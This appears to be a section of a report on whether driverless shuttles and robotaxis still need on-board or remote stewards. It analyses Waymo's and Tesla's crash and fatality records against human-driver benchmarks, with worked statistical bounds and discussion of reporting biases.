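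When satellite positioning fails, the WATonoBus uses light poles, building walls and kerbs to work out where it is, but only for long enough to stop safely. A firm stop from 20 km/h takes about 8 m. Somebody must then restart the service. Two years of service is good evidence that the design is practical in a Canadian winter. However, Bhatt and colleagues do not report how often the service had to be restarted this way, or how many takeovers and false stops there were, so we can't tell how much human help the shuttle needed.

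### Where the steward's work goes

The vehicle's software can take over some of the steward's tasks, while others pass to people who work elsewhere and usually act later. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Steward's task | Who or what can take it over | How soon they can act |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a junction is clear, passing a parked car | Vehicle software | At once |
| Reading traffic lights when a link fails | Vehicle cameras, while a technician repairs the link | At once, or hours if the cameras cannot read the lights |
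| Noticing that the road has changed | Fleet software, with map editors for doubtful cases | Hours to weeks |
| Driving past an overgrown branch | Better recognition software, or a maintenance crew | At once, or days to weeks |
| Interpreting an officer or an odd scene | A vision-language model or control-room staff | Seconds to minutes |
| Moving a vehicle that cannot restart | A field crew | Minutes to hours |

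A safety operator can deal with most of these problems within seconds, but updating a map or trimming a branch takes longer. Until then, the vehicle has to cope with the old map or the long branch, and if it can only stop and wait, it still needs a steward.

Whether replacing the steward saves money depends on scale. Amap can spread the cost of its map editors over 16 million km of road. To replace a single attendant, a town with one shuttle would have to pay a share of the costs of a map editor, a maintenance crew, a signal technician and a control room, and the attendant may be cheaper.

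## Do the safety records of driverless fleets show that stewards are unnecessary?

Unlike a town with one shuttle, Waymo can spread the cost of replacing on-board staff over thousands of cars. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. That distance is enough to test whether cars without a safety operator crash more often than human drivers do, at least on city streets.

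### The case for an empty driver's seat

The table compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas, per million miles. The figures to December 2024 come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles. The figures to June 2026 are Waymo's own.

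| Outcome | Period | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash worth reporting to the police | To December 2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Injury crash | To December 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Any reported injury | To June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | To June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | To June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

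Waymo shows its intervals only in charts. The intervals in the table are calculated from its crash counts and treat the human rate as exact. The serious-injury figure is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

Waymo's researchers published the latest peer-reviewed comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers. The newer data show the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had 404. The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48%, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from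 behind 40% less often, but the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

Insurance claims provide a separate check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

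Many of the remaining crashes begin with someone else's mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or opened an airbag, and found serious errors by other drivers in many of them.

### How to make a fair comparison

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, so researchers have to choose carefully which crashes and miles to count. Waymo's cars drove without staff almost entirely on ordinary streets, so both comparisons leave out freeway crashes and freeway miles. Including freeways, which are safer, would lower the human crash rate.

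The two comparisons match places differently. Teoh and colleagues use whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figures include Oakland. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose people have two crashes per million miles in a quiet district and six in a busy one, and Waymo does 80% of its driving in the busy district. The fair human rate is then

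0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2

and not the simple average of 4.

Both rates in the comparison also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so if the overall rate were crashes divided by everyone's miles, a single fleet would look almost twice as bad as it is.

Under-reporting is harder to correct for. A robotaxi company has had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes unreported to the police. Waymo adjusts for this by dividing the human injury rate by 0.68. Teoh and colleagues instead read the federal reports on 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept only the 159 where the answer was yes or maybe. The test is subjective but fits the records fairly well. The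 reports mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

Injury crashes are a better measure of safety than total crashes because they matter more and are harder to overlook than scrapes. But they are rarer, so a fleet must drive more miles before the result is clear.

### Which objections change the result?

The under-reporting correction is an estimate, and national averages may not suit every city. Without the correction, the human injury rate in Waymo's comparison falls from 3.77 to 2.56, and Waymo's reduction relative to that rate falls from 82% to 74%.

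The choice of area matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues have 1.27, because they include quieter suburbs and don't correct for unreported crashes. Even the least favourable comparison, between Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 and the overall human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS study, gives a 55% reduction.

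Empty cars also make the record look better, because nobody inside can get hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues included, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, the total would rise from 21 to about 29, and the reduction would fall from 75% to 66%. The 75% is lower than the table's 81% because it includes crashes with unknown injuries. Jang (2026) attributes about 42% of the gap in injury share between driverless and human crashes to empty cars in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Waymo replies that putting fewer people at risk is a real benefit, and that its airbag figures, which do not depend on passengers, show a similar reduction.

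Another objection is that the companies wrote the crash reports themselves. Jang used a language model to determine from companies' accounts which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striker, but the model identified it as such in only seven, apparently because of the companies' wording. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of account when they judged that Waymo was or may have been the main contributor to only 10 of the 64 crashes, so the true number could be higher. This problem affects the crash rates less because they don't depend on blame. Jang also avoided it by using the contact points alone, and found about 12 rear-end crashes in which a driverless car was the striker for every 100 in which another vehicle struck it, whereas the two numbers are equal among human drivers.

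The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's cars are still safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate, but the data do not show that they are safer than a sober, attentive one. A bus company would naturally compare them with its own trained drivers, whose record is probably better than the average motorist's.

### What can the deaths show?

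Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet takes years to produce useful evidence about them. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−λN). This chance is 5% when λN is about 3. After N miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

3 / N

The US traffic death rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than 1.10, and each death would increase the number of miles needed.

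| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed to match 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 270 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 430 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 570 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 700 million |

Waymo's total in June was almost exactly 270 million, but its cars had already been in fatal crashes. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) counts three through August 2026 and notes that their causes remain unproven. The three are probably the following crashes. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability, an online incident tracker. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit him, according to the federal report described in Tucson.com's *Data* (2026). In Dallas, a car hit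 a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

With two deaths by June, Waymo's death rate was 0.74 per 100 million miles, but the upper bound of the estimate was 2.3. The true rate could therefore be well below the national rate or twice as high.

The national rate is a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads and counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. In the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been involved in fatal crashes about six times by June, but they were involved twice. An average human fleet driving the same distance would have two or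 fewer involvements about 6% of the time. Including the August death and two more months of driving at the spring's pace raises that chance to about 10%.

The evidence on deaths therefore leans in Waymo's favour but is not conclusive, and Waymo itself says it has too few miles for a separate comparison. If the three deaths are left out because another vehicle apparently set off each crash, the same rule must apply to the human drivers, many of whom were also caught up in somebody else's crash.

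### Tesla's record with and without staff

Tesla's record is much shorter, at 3.1 million miles without a safety employee on board. Its cars drove those miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, about two-thirds of them in Austin. According to Tesla Mag, Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 crashes with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

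If Tesla's cars were exactly as dangerous as those human drivers, the chance of no airbag crashes would be e^(−4.1), or about 2%. The absence of such crashes is therefore fairly good evidence that the cars do better. The chance of hitting no pedestrian or cyclist would be 59%, so the fact that they hit none is very weak evidence.

Tesla's count of zero injuries depends on a rule that includes an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. The rule excludes a case in which a crash threw an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Waymo's cars were the striking vehicle in only 11 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, so a similar rule would exclude most of those crashes.

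The federal files contain more crashes than Tesla's summary. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 24 driverless crashes through September in nearly 2 million miles, including one that sent somebody to hospital. These data don't establish the title's claim, because the comparison with humans depends on how many of the crashes were serious enough to report to the police. If all 24 were, Tesla's rate would be about 12 per million miles, three times the human rate in the IIHS study. If only 22% were, as in that study's sample, Tesla's rate would be about a third lower than the human one. The true share is probably above 22%, because federal rules have excluded more of the most minor crashes since June 2025.

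Motorhead also found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them since the cars began running without staff. It found no such crashes among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Remote driving is therefore a small source of crashes for Tesla.

The record with staff on board looks no better. By early 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis in roughly 800,000 miles, most of them with a safety monitor in the car, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (2026). That is one crash every 57,000 miles, compared with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. Under-reporting by human drivers weakens this comparison too. The monitors may also have prevented an unknown number of crashes.

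Tesla's driverless rate of about one crash every 83,000 miles does not show that removing the monitors helped, because the software and the reporting rules had also changed in the meantime. Tesla has also kept its driverless cars mostly at low speeds and away from motorways, often in a small part of each city, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026).

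Tesla has driven nearly nine-tenths of its driverless miles since its July results, when *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported the earlier total. Waymo still drives about seven times as far each week, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), so the gap between the two companies' total miles is growing.

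### Does the record belong to the car or to the whole operation?

Waymo's crash record comes from cars supported by remote assistants, map editors, field crews and managers who decide when the cars may drive, so it cannot show how safe the cars would be without these people. Waymo says that remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely, which largely concedes the critics' point.

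But human assistants cannot explain most of the reduction in crashes. An assistant cannot brake the vehicle and takes seconds to answer, and a collision at a junction often develops in less time. The software must therefore account for most of the 96% reduction in crashes at junctions.

Managers could have more influence by keeping cars off the road in bad conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads. This limits where the result applies, but the human benchmark covers much the same places, so the comparison is still fair there. Neither comparison matches the weather hour by hour, but in the IIHS study only 5% of the human crashes and 3% of Waymo's happened on wet roads, and excluding them barely changes the ratio. Avoiding storms therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage in these mostly dry cities, though it could explain much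 more in Oslo.

Critics also argue that average crash rates can hide faults shared by a whole fleet. The school-bus fault affected every driverless Waymo car but caused no known collision, so the crash rates don't reflect it. Tesla's crash figures have a similar gap. NHTSA is examining reports that the company's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, also without any collisions, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

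The averages already include any shared fault that has hurt people, and they remain very favourable. A single fault would have had to cause about 55 serious crashes to cancel Waymo's safety advantage so far. That is reassuring about the past, but the confidence intervals are calculated as if crashes happen independently. If one bad software release could cause a dozen crashes in an afternoon, the intervals are too narrow. Remote staff would be a weak defence then, because many cars would need them at once.

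Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, so the good record of older versions could hide a bad one for a new version. Its quarterly figures allow a partial check. The figures to March 2026 imply three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance. By June the number expected of human drivers had risen to 58, but Waymo's total was still three. The newest 50.7 million miles therefore added no such crashes, where human drivers would have had about eight. If Waymo's cars had these crashes as often as human drivers do, the chance of seeing none over that distance would be about three in 10,000. A few cases may still be missing, because Waymo waits for police reports before it classifies a crash as serious.

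When a fleet enters a new city, more of the safety evidence has to be gathered again. Teoh and colleagues counted two Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles in Austin, which put the company's rate 3% above the human one, but two crashes are far too few to judge by. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 21 million miles in Austin, and 87% fewer after 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Since all five cities in Waymo's data show large reductions, a sixth American city with similar streets probably would too. But none of the five has much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

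### What follows for each kind of steward?

For Waymo's cars on city streets, the record is strong evidence that an on-board safety operator would prevent very few crashes. Waymo was or may have been the main contributor to 10 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or one every 5 million miles. At an average of 20 mph, 5 million miles takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one operator. Nobody could stay alert for an event that rare. Even if the companies' accounts hid half of such crashes, the operator would wait more than 60 years for each one.

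The same argument does not work for freeways. The comparisons leave them out, and Waymo has put specialists back behind the wheel there. The argument is also premature for Tesla and for companies that publish no mileage. Besides preventing crashes, an operator would have to prevent errors that rarely led to them, such as illegally passing school buses and driving into closed lanes.

No comparison in this section tests a fleet without remote staff and field crews, so the safety record cannot show that they are unnecessary. The federal files contain direct evidence of some of their work. In 791 of the 2,450 crashes that Jang examined, or about a third, a tow truck took away only the automated vehicle, and in 159 it took away the other party's. Jang attributes this to companies sending someone to collect any car that cannot resume driving by itself. Damage does not explain the difference, because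 the automated vehicle was usually the one standing still.

**Small shuttle operators** have no comparable record and cannot borrow Waymo's, because their vehicles use different sensors and software. Using the human injury rate of 1.49 per million miles, a shuttle would need

3 / 1.49 = 2 million miles

without an injury crash to show that it was no worse. The Cary shuttle drove about 790 miles in 13 weeks. At that pace, one shuttle would need more than 600 years, while 100 shuttles with the same driving system could do it in about six if their operators pooled the data.

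Operators would also have to count injuries that the robotaxi comparisons leave out. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, so its crash count would not include a passenger who slid to the floor during a false stop, as one did in Columbus.
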